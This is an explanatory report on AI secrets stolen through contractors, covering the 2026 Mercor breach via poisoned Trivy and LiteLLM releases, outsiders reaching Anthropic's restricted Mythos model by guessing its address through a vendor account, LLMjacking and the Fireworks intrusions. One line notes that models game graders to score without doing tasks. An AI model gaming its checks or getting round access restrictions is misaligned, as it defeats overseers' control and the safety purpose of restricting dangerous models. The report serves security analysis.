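# Theft of AI technology through contractor networks

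## What contractors hold and why thieves want it

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, hire outside firms for much of the work. These firms rent them computers, supply office software, test models before release and recruit the people who write and grade training examples. The firms and individuals, with the systems and accounts they use for the job, make up an AI company's contractor network. Contractors need some of the company's secrets to do their work, so a thief can steal those secrets from a contractor instead of the company. In 2026, attackers breached Mercor, which supplied training data to several competing AI companies, and Meta paused its work with the firm, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

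### What there is to steal

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of it. Developers then train it further on examples that people wrote for this purpose, people's ratings of its answers, and practice tasks that a computer can grade. The magazine feature *Feeding the machine* describes how ratings made ChatGPT fluent. Contractors scored chatbot answers, and a second model learned to predict those scores. Training then rewarded ChatGPT for answers that the second model predicted people would like.

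Model weights are the numbers this training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats them as the end product of hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, and warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and pass on the unrestricted version. The company cannot recall a stolen copy and can only wait for newer models to make it obsolete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, list potential weight thieves from amateur hackers to states, but knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A data vendor does not need the weights, so the other assets matter more in thefts through vendors.

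Training data is the most obvious target. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data firms, quotes 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of what a user did in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost a buyer 10 to 30 million yuan, which a thief avoids paying. The owner can still train on the stolen data but no longer has exclusive use of it. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, heard from two founders that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If a set of tasks sells for $100,000 to each of several labs, sole ownership costs $400,000 to $500,000, and a leak wipes out most of the value the buyer paid for.

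The training recipe is the knowledge of which data to choose, what to tell the labellers, how to grade and what the model should practise on. Much of it now takes the form of practice environments. An environment might be a working imitation of a spreadsheet program. In one task, the model has to build a particular table, and a grader, usually another piece of software, compares the result with a reference solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. The semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

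The grader is often the expensive part. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, and one founder told Barber and Denain that closing those gaps takes "many many iterations". A thief who copies the finished grader skips that work. The company can change its method afterwards, but a rival who has read the old one knows what worked and can use it to make new data. The Next Web therefore ranked losing a method as worse than losing a dataset. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how developers can keep tampering out of their models, calls the field of securing such algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped". The loss of test questions is less lasting, because the company can write a new test. Huxiu reports unconfirmed rumours that firms pay for such questions to climb public rankings.

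Stolen source code gives a thief working tools and shows where they are vulnerable. The owner can fix the vulnerabilities, but anyone who has read the code will still know the design.

A credential is a password, key or token that proves its holder may enter a system. A stolen credential is the one loss that a company can properly reverse, because it can cancel the credential and issue another in minutes. Canceling it does not recover anything the thief has already copied.

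Similarly, an intruder with access to an unreleased model sees early what it can do, perhaps without the safeguards that the public version will have, and can save its answers until someone closes the account. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) rates the weights of a model in internal use as probably no easier to steal than those of a public one, and possibly harder. A tester's login may well be easier to steal than the weights.

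### Who the contractors are

| Contractor | What it does | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Recruits people to write, label or grade training data; often builds environments and tests as well | Labelling instructions, grading rules, finished data, keys to models under test, workers' identity papers |
| Gig worker | Labels or grades for a vendor, often from home | One project's instructions, a slice of its data, a login |
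| Inference provider | Runs AI models on its own machines and answers requests on behalf of customers | Weights of the models it serves, customers' questions and the answers |
| Cloud host | Rents out computers and storage | The machines on which weights, data and code sit |
| Outside evaluator | Tests models for ability and danger, often before release | Access to unreleased models, test questions, results |
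| Analytics or office-software firm | Measures website use, stores documents, carries messages | Customers' contact details, usage records, internal documents |
| Chip supplier | Designs or makes processors | Order sizes, delivery dates, requirements of future systems |

Some firms fit more than one of these rows. Innodata, a US-listed vendor, sells training data, evaluation and simulated attacks on models. Innodata's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) reports 12,200 workers in more than 70 countries, and the company's customers include five of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies. Innodata tells shareholders that this work gives it "early exposure to emerging model capabilities", which it uses in designing its own products. Amazon is both a host for Anthropic and a competitor. It rents computers to Anthropic and, as Fortune (2026) noted, also sells rival models through its Bedrock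 platform.

### Why companies outsource, and why they share

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes an industry that grew up to make specialised data to order once scraping the web was no longer enough. Judging medical advice takes medical training, and an AI company that needs two hundred doctors this month and none the next has little reason to employ them. Vendors supply these experts, and their selling point, as one founder told Barber and Denain, is that "they have the guys". Customers can also drop a vendor easily. Innodata's, for example, can generally end their agreements on 30 to 90 days' notice.

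Barber and Denain list confidentiality and saving the vendor's margin among AI companies' reasons for building environments in-house, and one founder had noticed "substantially more in-housing" recently. But AI companies still spend large sums on outside vendors. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, according to a September 2025 news report that Barber and Denain cite.

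AI companies share vendors for the same economic reasons. A pool of vetted specialists is costly to build, only a handful of companies buy at this scale, and a vendor that served just one of them would have idle workers between projects. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of AI models, and that it named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Some know-how passes between rivals with everyone's consent. For example, Innodata's customers generally keep their data and the finished work, while Innodata keeps its general methods and any improvements to them, and reuses both on other customers' projects.

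Customers object when the vendor stops being neutral. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then a leading data vendor, for $14.3 billion. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* (Buteau) cites Reuters reporting that Google planned to leave because rival labs feared that strategic and technical information would leak. Other vendors seem to have picked up the work. Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million by September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that customers leaving Scale might partly explain the growth. If so, the labs that left Scale over Meta's stake still shared their new vendor with competitors.

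### One labelling task, from the company to a laptop and back

Suppose an AI company, Larch, wants its next model to find mistakes in commercial leases. It hires a data vendor, Quill, which finds Dana, a property lawyer who takes evening work. All three are invented, and real arrangements vary. The numbers in brackets mark where a copy of something stays behind.

A researcher at Larch writes ten pages of instructions covering what a good answer contains, how many points each part earns, and three examples of the current model getting it wrong. The document is stored in Larch's files (1). The researcher uploads it to a folder that Quill rents from a file-sharing firm (2), and Quill's project manager downloads it to a laptop (3). Quill's engineers load it into their labelling platform, which keeps it in a database (4) and in the nightly backup (5). They also save a key to Larch's unreleased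 model in the platform's settings (6) so the platform can fetch answers for Dana to grade. The database may be hosted almost anywhere. Innodata, for comparison, keeps data in its own data centres, in its customers' data centres and with four cloud hosts.

Quill already has Dana's passport scan and a video of the job interview (7). Dana logs in from home and saves the instructions as a file to read on the train (8). A time-tracking program takes a screenshot every few minutes and sends it to its maker (9). One rule is unclear, so Dana pastes it into a chat group where the project's workers help one another (10). The lease is long and Dana is paid by the task, so Dana also pastes the lease and the grading rules into a public chatbot (11), which may belong to one of Larch's competitors. This last step is plausible, since a researcher told Barber and Denain that one of the worries was how to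 make sure that contractors are not "just using LLMs".

Dana grades two answers from the model and writes a better one. A second lawyer checks the work on another laptop (12). Quill delivers the batch to storage that Larch rents from its cloud host (13) and keeps an archive in case of a dispute over the invoice (14). Larch trains on the batch and keeps the logs (15). SemiAnalysis reports that labs preserve the records of earlier training runs and use them in later ones, so this copy could still exist after Larch has replaced the model several times.

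Larch administers three of the fifteen places: its own files, its rented storage and its logs. It can also cancel the key. It depends on Quill for the other copies, and Quill depends on Dana and the other lawyer for those on the laptops, in the chat group and with the chatbot's maker. Giving Quill notice would stop new copies but leave the old ones where they are. A thief would also get much more from some places than from others. Dana's laptop holds one project's instructions and a few leases, while Quill's database holds the whole project and, unless Quill keeps its customers' data strictly separate, the projects of Larch's rivals too.

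### Who steals

Which of those places an intruder tries depends on who the intruder is. States want the capability itself, and they want to know how far another country has got. Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026) that training data serves both purposes, since it also reflects the priorities of the labs that ordered it and so shows where their models are heading. A state can also take its time, or place someone inside a supplier.

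Extortion groups steal data and demand payment not to publish or sell it. They do not need to understand a grading rule, because their leverage comes from the threat of publication. Dana's passport scan may therefore serve them as well as Larch's instructions do, which makes the vendor's database their natural target.

Hobbyists break in out of curiosity, to gain status among their peers, or to use a model early or for free. A working login is usually enough for them. Rival firms stand to gain most from the recipe because they have the staff and computers to use it immediately, but they also have the most to lose in court.

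Any of these can work through an insider. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden tampering in AI models, points out that outsiders must get past a company's defences, while insiders already have valid credentials and know the systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* counts contractors with privileged access as insiders, and considers that some insiders may act for foreign governments or criminal organisations. RAND, a US policy research institute, grades security by the strongest attacker it would stop, but a weaker attacker can pass on what it steals. For example, a group that steals for ransom can sell to a state that would never have targeted the vendor itself.

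### Theft, distillation and purchase

Public debate often conflates theft with other ways a company can lose its lead to a competitor. Theft means taking something without permission, whether by breaking in or by abusing access granted for another purpose.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. It requires many questions but no break-in, and it produces an imitation of the original model's behaviour without obtaining its weights. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid customers to build competing models this way. Distillation is harder to distinguish from theft when the person asking the questions has no right to the account. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to leading American models in China. Anyone who buys this access can use it for distillation.

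Lawful purchase is the simplest route and may be among the largest. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites Forbes reporting that the six biggest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That figure covers labelling services broadly, and nobody has published a separate one for practice environments. Dagher wants the US government to stop these sales and thinks existing law would allow it. Scale says it turns such customers away. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that in December 2026 the founders of Scale and Micro1 attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Both companies compete with Mercor, so the critics have a commercial interest in the quarrel. Mercor's head denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The accusation and the denial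 concern different acts, because a vendor can sell a Chinese lab data it made itself without handing over anything that belongs to an American lab.

Whether a sale counts as theft depends on who owned the goods. If Quill writes its own lease tasks and sells them to both Larch and a lab in Beijing, that is trade, and securing Quill's database would not prevent it. If Larch paid for exclusive rights and Quill sells the tasks again anyway, Quill has broken its contract and perhaps trade secret law. If Dana sells the file saved for the train, that is theft, even without a break-in.

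## The Mercor breach of 2026

The theft from Mercor, a data vendor whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, involved a break-in and is the best-documented case of its kind. Attackers tampered with a security scanner called Trivy and through it obtained the credentials that the makers of another program, LiteLLM, used to publish new versions. On 24 March 2026 they used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, and Mercor was one of the companies affected. The firms behind Trivy and LiteLLM have described their own parts in detail, but most of what the public knows about events inside Mercor comes from the thieves and from people suing the company.

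### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known security weaknesses. Development teams often run it automatically inside their build system, which tests their code and packages it for release. A build system may also hold the credentials for publishing the software, so a tampered tool running there can sometimes read those credentials.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attack began in late February. The attackers extracted a high-privilege access token through a configuration mistake in the automated release process for Trivy, which Aqua maintains. The Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials on 1 March, but it missed some, and the attackers used those to keep their access.

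They used it on 19 March. Teams that run Trivy usually refer to it by a version label, which points to a particular copy of the code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on one Trivy component, and all seven on another, to point to altered copies. They also forged the copies' author names, dates and descriptions to match the originals. Teams that had changed nothing were running the attackers' code. It collected credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the result they expected.

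The Trivy team removed the tampered files about three hours after the attackers moved the first labels, although Aqua Security counts one component as unsafe until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers returned, released two more tampered copies and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua's paid products seem to have been unaffected because the company builds them in a separate system and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a review.

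The malware contained a comment naming it "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems to steal data, demand ransoms and mine cryptocurrency. Aqua Security says the label could be a false flag, but considers the attribution plausible because the tools and targets resembled the group's earlier work.

LiteLLM is a free library that lets an application use AI models from many providers through one interface. Its build system ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three factors that let attackers gain access through this check.

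- Every stage of the build shared one environment, so a tampered tool in one stage could reach credentials meant for another.
- The credentials for publishing LiteLLM sat in that environment permanently. A thief could copy them and use them days later.
- LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy it used, so its build system could pick up a tampered release without anyone choosing it.

Any one of three precautions would probably have stopped the attack. A scanner running in its own environment would have found no publishing credentials. Credentials that expired within minutes would have been useless by 24 March. An older copy of Trivy would have been clean, provided LiteLLM had pinned the exact code and not just a label that the attackers could move.

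LiteLLM also had four days to react. Aqua published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March, but LiteLLM did not replace its credentials until after the attackers had used them on 24 March.

Dholakia and Jaff present this explanation as their current understanding and brought in Mandiant, Google's cybersecurity firm, to confirm it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause. PyPI is the public index from which programmers download Python software, including LiteLLM. Its staff worked with LiteLLM's team on the response and may have learned the cause from them, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

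### Two poisoned versions

The attackers skipped LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The first version had malicious code in the part of LiteLLM that passes requests on to AI services. The second also ran its code every time Python started on the machine, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Both searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

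FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. A plugin in an engineer's code editor depended on LiteLLM and installed the malicious version, 1.82.8. The malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, and the engineer investigated. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on for longer.

Accounts differ on how long the poisoned versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, which blocked further downloads. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which makes the interval 2 hours 59 minutes. The security company Snyk gives the same quarantine time in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

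The 40-minute figure is almost certainly wrong. PyPI received its first report of malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and took another 1 hour 12 minutes to act on it, a total of 2 hours 31 minutes. PyPI imposed the quarantine itself, so it is in the best position to know the timing. Its figure differs from the NHS one by 27 minutes, which neither source explains, so two and a half to three hours is a fair summary.

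A company checking whether it was exposed could miss a poisoned installation if it looked only at the first 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) avoids this problem by telling users to check everything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the files by 16:00.

The attack probably took place on 24 March, the date given by LiteLLM, FutureSearch, Snyk and NHS England. The Next Web gives 27 March, and reports that one of the lawsuits against Mercor does too. The later date is probably that of the attack on a second Python package, Telnyx, which Datadog Security Labs says the same campaign poisoned on 27 March.

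PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned LiteLLM versions in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. The normal rate for LiteLLM as a whole is about 1,700 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations take whatever version is newest. FutureSearch published a lower count of 47,000 downloads, but it covers only 46 minutes, less than a third of the period that PyPI measured.

Neither number is a count of victims, because an automated build can download the same package many times a day and one company may run hundreds of builds. But a company could also receive LiteLLM without choosing it, as FutureSearch's engineer did. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the poisoned versions.

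Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because it was locked to an older version. Users of LiteLLM's cloud service were also safe. Mercor has not said publicly how it used LiteLLM or which of its machines installed a poisoned copy.

### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

On 30 March the extortion group Lapsus$ announced that it had stolen Mercor's data. Lapsus$ is older than TeamPCP and better known for tricking people into giving up their logins. Mercor confirmed a breach the next day. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a running log at the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes Mercor as the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of the campaign.

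Mercor told Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. It said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside forensic experts were investigating, but it did not answer Nolan's specific questions about Lapsus$. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, also asked about the group's claims and got no immediate reply.

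Lapsus$ was much more specific, claiming about 4 terabytes of data in total. Hartman, citing a TechCrunch report, breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. These add up to 4.15 terabytes, which is consistent with the claimed total.

The group also published samples. According to Nolan, TechCrunch's reporters saw what appeared to be Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos that seemed to show Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's files, but they cannot confirm the total, which an extortion group has reason to exaggerate.

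Later coverage did not clearly separate what the hackers claimed from what had been confirmed. The Next Web wrote that Mercor "subsequently found" that the breach had exposed about 4 terabytes, but attributed the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' own claims. The court filings are weak support because a plaintiff who writes a complaint days after a breach has little to go on except news reports, and those reports took the figure from Lapsus$. The same number can therefore appear on a leak site, in an article and in a lawsuit without independent confirmation.

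### How Lapsus$ got the data

It is unclear how the poisoned software connects to the stolen files. Mercor tied its breach to LiteLLM. Lapsus$ described what sounds like a different route, saying it entered through Tailscale, a service that gives staff private remote access to a company's network. Hartman reports that the attackers used a stolen Tailscale credential, but VPNCentral's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise as Lapsus$ claims it stole* treats the Tailscale route as the group's own claim, which nobody had publicly verified.

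Both accounts could be true. The malware in LiteLLM collected many kinds of credentials from the machines it ran on, possibly including a Tailscale key. TeamPCP could then have passed the key to Lapsus$. Nolan notes that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz believed the two groups had recently started working together, and that TeamPCP had said publicly that it wanted to partner with extortion groups.

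Alternatively, TeamPCP may have copied the files itself and given them to Lapsus$ to sell. Lapsus$ could also have obtained a login by its usual methods at about the same time, without relying on LiteLLM. Mercor's statement makes this last explanation less likely, but the company made the statement before its investigation had finished.

The timing is consistent with a stolen credential. Hartman summarises an investigation by Wiz into what TeamPCP did after other thefts. The group used an automated tool to test which stolen keys still worked, and it began exploring the victim's cloud account within 24 hours of finding a working one. The Lapsus$ announcement came six days after the poisoned release. Copying 4 terabytes in six days requires an average of about 62 megabits per second, a speed that many home connections reach. The claimed volume is therefore possible, but this does not show that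 the claim is true.

If the poisoned package exposed a credential, Mercor could have limited the damage by cancelling every credential on the affected machines as soon as the warnings appeared on 24 March. But if Lapsus$ tricked an employee, cancelling those credentials would not have kept it out. Mercor's forensic investigators are most likely to know how Lapsus$ got in, but as of early April the company had not told the public.

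### Customers, workers and investors

Meta's pause was the strongest reaction. The Next Web, citing an article in Wired, reports that the pause had no end date. Meta made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its current projects running. Google was reportedly assessing its exposure. The article also lists Anthropic among the companies investigating, but adds that Anthropic had not commented publicly, so the evidence for an inquiry there is weaker.

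Contractors sued Mercor over the breach. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a proposed class action in the federal court for Northern California on 1 April, one day after Mercor confirmed the breach. She argues that Mercor relied on outside software without monitoring it adequately and so exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. HR Dive counted at least four such cases that month, all brought by independent contractors who had found work through Mercor. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. One of the early suits named Mercor as the only defendant, leaving out LiteLLM's makers, according to ComplianceHub (2026), a small compliance website.

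The suits concern people's private information, not the AI companies' secrets. The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers, according to an extract of the Journal's article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. The complaints also mention Social Security numbers. Workers cannot replace their facial data once it is stolen. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, points out that video of a person linked to their identity details makes convincing impersonation much easier.

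One complaint also alleged that Mercor had broken federal rules by sharing background checks and other vetting data with its partners. The law firm Hausfeld filed its own suit on 21 April. Its description of the theft in *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) relies on public reporting and other filings, which again limits what the lawsuits can add as evidence. It is unclear how far the cases had progressed by late 2026. They would become much more informative if a judge ordered Mercor to hand over its forensic findings.

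Investors and most customers seem to have been less troubled by the breach than Meta, which had still not returned as a customer in late July. A report in early April had put Mercor's annualised revenue at about $1 billion. By June it was $2 billion, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which is based on reporting by The Information. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported talks that would double the company's valuation to $20 billion. Mercor then raised $750 million at that valuation, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

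Mercor's revenue roughly doubled in a few months despite the loss of Meta, one of its largest potential buyers. The remaining AI companies evidently needed the data more than they feared another leak. The breach may still have cost Mercor money, since nobody has published how much Meta was paying and the company might have grown faster without the incident.

### Did the leak give China the labs' training methods?

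The most alarming account of the breach spread within days, but the evidence for its claims is uneven. According to TBPN Digest, the leak exposed state-of-the-art training data from every major AI lab, the data was worth billions of dollars, and China could now get it. If all of this is true, the breach would be one of the most damaging thefts in the industry's history.

None of the three groups of files that Lapsus$ listed consists of customers' training data or instructions. The source code would show how Mercor's platform works, the user database would mainly describe the people on it, and the interviews and passports contain nothing about how to train a model. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, considers the breach very serious but concedes that it is unclear how much finished data or process knowledge the files contained.

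The sizes of the leaked files are weak evidence of how much customer material they contained, because text takes up little space. Ten pages of labelling instructions come to perhaps 30 kilobytes, so a gigabyte could hold more than 30,000 such documents. The instructions for every project Mercor ever ran could fit in a small part of the 211-gigabyte database. Staff might also have discussed customers' requirements in the Slack messages and support tickets found in the samples. Outsiders later reportedly used details from the leak to find a restricted AI model, which suggests that some of the files concerned customers.

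Meta's decision is further evidence, since Meta knows what it had given Mercor and gave up a supplier over the breach. But a cautious company would pause work before it knew what had been taken, to avoid losing more. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated, perhaps because it had less at stake or judged the same risk differently. The customers' behaviour shows at most that they thought a loss of methods was possible.

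The phrase "every major lab" also needs qualifying. One theft from a shared vendor could affect several labs at once, but Mercor held only what the labs had given it or ordered from it. Labs also buy from Surge AI, Turing and other vendors, and do part of the work themselves. Even a complete copy of Mercor's systems would contain only part of each lab's training methods and data, and a thief would still lack the model weights and most of the knowledge needed to run a large training programme.

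The figure of billions looks too high if it refers to what the data cost. 茄子 notes that Mercor's revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. Customers therefore paid less than $614 million in 2025 and, since revenue was rising, less than about $307 million in the first quarter of 2026. Earlier years add little because Mercor was much smaller then. Everything Mercor had sold by the time of the breach probably cost its customers no more than about $1 billion. A lab might value the data at several times what it paid, but a figure in the billions still assumes that every project leaked.

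Kannegieter instead compares the asking price with what Mercor paid for the work. The thieves allegedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files cover a large share of Mercor's projects, a buyer would get years of expert work for less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. This is a sound argument about the cost of replacing the data, but it depends entirely on the files covering that much of Mercor's work.

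The $1 million asking price is very weak evidence of what the files are worth. A low price could mean that they contain little of use, but it could equally reflect the difficulty of selling stolen data. A buyer cannot inspect 4 terabytes before paying and has no legal recourse if the files are junk. The companies best able to use the data also risk the most if they are caught with it. The seller can also sell the same files repeatedly, and so could earn more than $1 million in total.

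Based on their record, Kannegieter expects that Chinese developers "will surely try" to get the data. Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale, and OpenAI raised similar concerns. This is a reason to expect interest, but it does not show that anyone bought the files, and no buyer, Chinese or otherwise, is publicly known. The Next Web reported that Lapsus$ was auctioning the data, which would normally mean one buyer, but the terms of sale are uncertain and a non-exclusive sale could have many.

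A Chinese lab could also lawfully order new data from Mercor, which has been seeking Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Only rival labs' own instructions and methods would be unavailable this way, and there is the least public evidence that those files were stolen.

The claim that China obtained frontier training methods through Mercor is unproven. There is better evidence that some information about how AI companies train their models may have left Mercor, and that criminals offered the stolen archive to anyone willing to pay. That is already a serious problem for labs deciding what to entrust to a vendor. They should assume that a rival may have read whatever they gave Mercor before the breach, even though nobody can say which rival.

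### How far one case goes

The first stages of the attack show that an intruder can get from a free tool to the suppliers of AI companies without attacking an AI company. OpenAI and Meta could have had data at risk even if their own security had been perfect. They probably had no say in which scanner LiteLLM used and may not have known that Mercor used LiteLLM.

The breach is a poor guide to how often such thefts happen. The public learned of the poisoned packages quickly because the malware crashed a machine, and learned of the theft because extortion groups advertise. A rival firm or an intelligence service that wanted Mercor's files for its own use would have had no reason to announce the theft. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent thieves who publicize their thefts. Even within this campaign, the number of victims is uncertain. Mercor spoke of thousands of affected companies,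 but on 1 April Hartman still listed the alleged thefts from AstraZeneca and Databricks as unconfirmed by either company.

That same week, on 30 and 31 March, attackers used the same method to poison Axios, another widely used software package. Google's threat researchers attributed the attack to a North Korean group. The attackers had an access token belonging to one of the package's maintainers. Hartman notes that TeamPCP's malware collected this type of token, but nobody had established where the North Koreans got it. Either a state had obtained a token that criminals had stolen for money only days earlier, or two unrelated groups had found the same weakness.

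## Breaches at vendors with model access and at hosting firms

Outsiders reportedly found Claude Mythos Preview with help from the Mercor leak. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Mercor had mostly held information about people and projects, while the contractor in the Mythos case had access to the model itself.

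### Mythos and the guessed address

Anthropic intended Mythos for a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. The model was evidently also accessible from at least one contractor's systems. Bloomberg first reported the unauthorized access on 21 April, and most later accounts rely on its reporting.

According to Fortune's (2026) summary of that reporting, one member of a private online group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed where the model was. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports the group's own claim that it based the guess on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models and on details from the Mercor leak.

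If a server checks which models each account may use, it will refuse an unauthorized user who guesses a model's address. Either the contractor's environment did not make that check for Mythos, or the contractor's account had permission to use the model and the group used that account.

The group gained access to Mythos. It had been using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's story, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). Screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the account and are good evidence that the group had access, but they cannot show what it did with the model over the preceding days. Anthropic's or the vendor's logs might show that.

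The public learned of the access because someone told a journalist. According to Fortune, the group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic had probably not noticed, although it may have left the account open to watch the group.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through "one of our third-party vendor environments", without confirming that the access took place or naming the vendor. The company also said it had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. That could be true even if all the group's claims are true, because someone can use a model through a contractor's account without entering Anthropic's core systems.

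Accounts of the method differ. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security said in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users had reportedly just changed a model name, which suggests an ordinary request to an existing account. Jeff Brown, a security specialist at IANS, listed shared credentials among the causes. Both were commenting on news reports. The date is also slightly uncertain, since SiliconANGLE and The Next Web say the group got in on the day of the announcement and eWeek says days after the release.

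### Stolen use and stolen weights

As far as anyone has reported, the group never had the weights of Mythos. A person who uses a model through a login sends questions to machines that the owner or a supplier controls. The owner can record the questions, refuse some of them, slow the account down or close it. A thief with the weights escapes all of these controls but needs expensive hardware to run a large model, while a stolen login works from a laptop.

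If someone had used Mythos to find weaknesses in a bank's software, the findings would stay useful after Anthropic closed the account, until the bank fixed the weaknesses. Saved answers can also be used to train another model (distillation), although a few people chatting for a couple of weeks would probably collect too few to reproduce much of a leading model's ability.

How much worse it is to lose the weights than a login depends on what the owner wants to protect. Stolen weights are a far greater threat to Anthropic's investment, because a rival with a copy could offer the same model without having paid to train it. But Anthropic restricted Mythos to keep a dangerous ability away from people who might misuse it, and a stolen login defeats that purpose for as long as it works, even if the weights are secure.

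Criminals also take over companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access, leaving the companies with the bill. This is known as "LLMjacking". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it.

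### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, blamed a group in this trade for a breach in October 2026. Fireworks runs open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, and helps customers train and test their own versions. It therefore held customers' datasets, partly trained models and billing records, as well as keys that customers had stored so their jobs could reach other services.

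The attackers entered twice. On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. These settings included customers' keys. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the internal credentials.

The second intrusion came through one of Fireworks' own contractors, a cloud company that hosted its research machines. The cloud company had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data.

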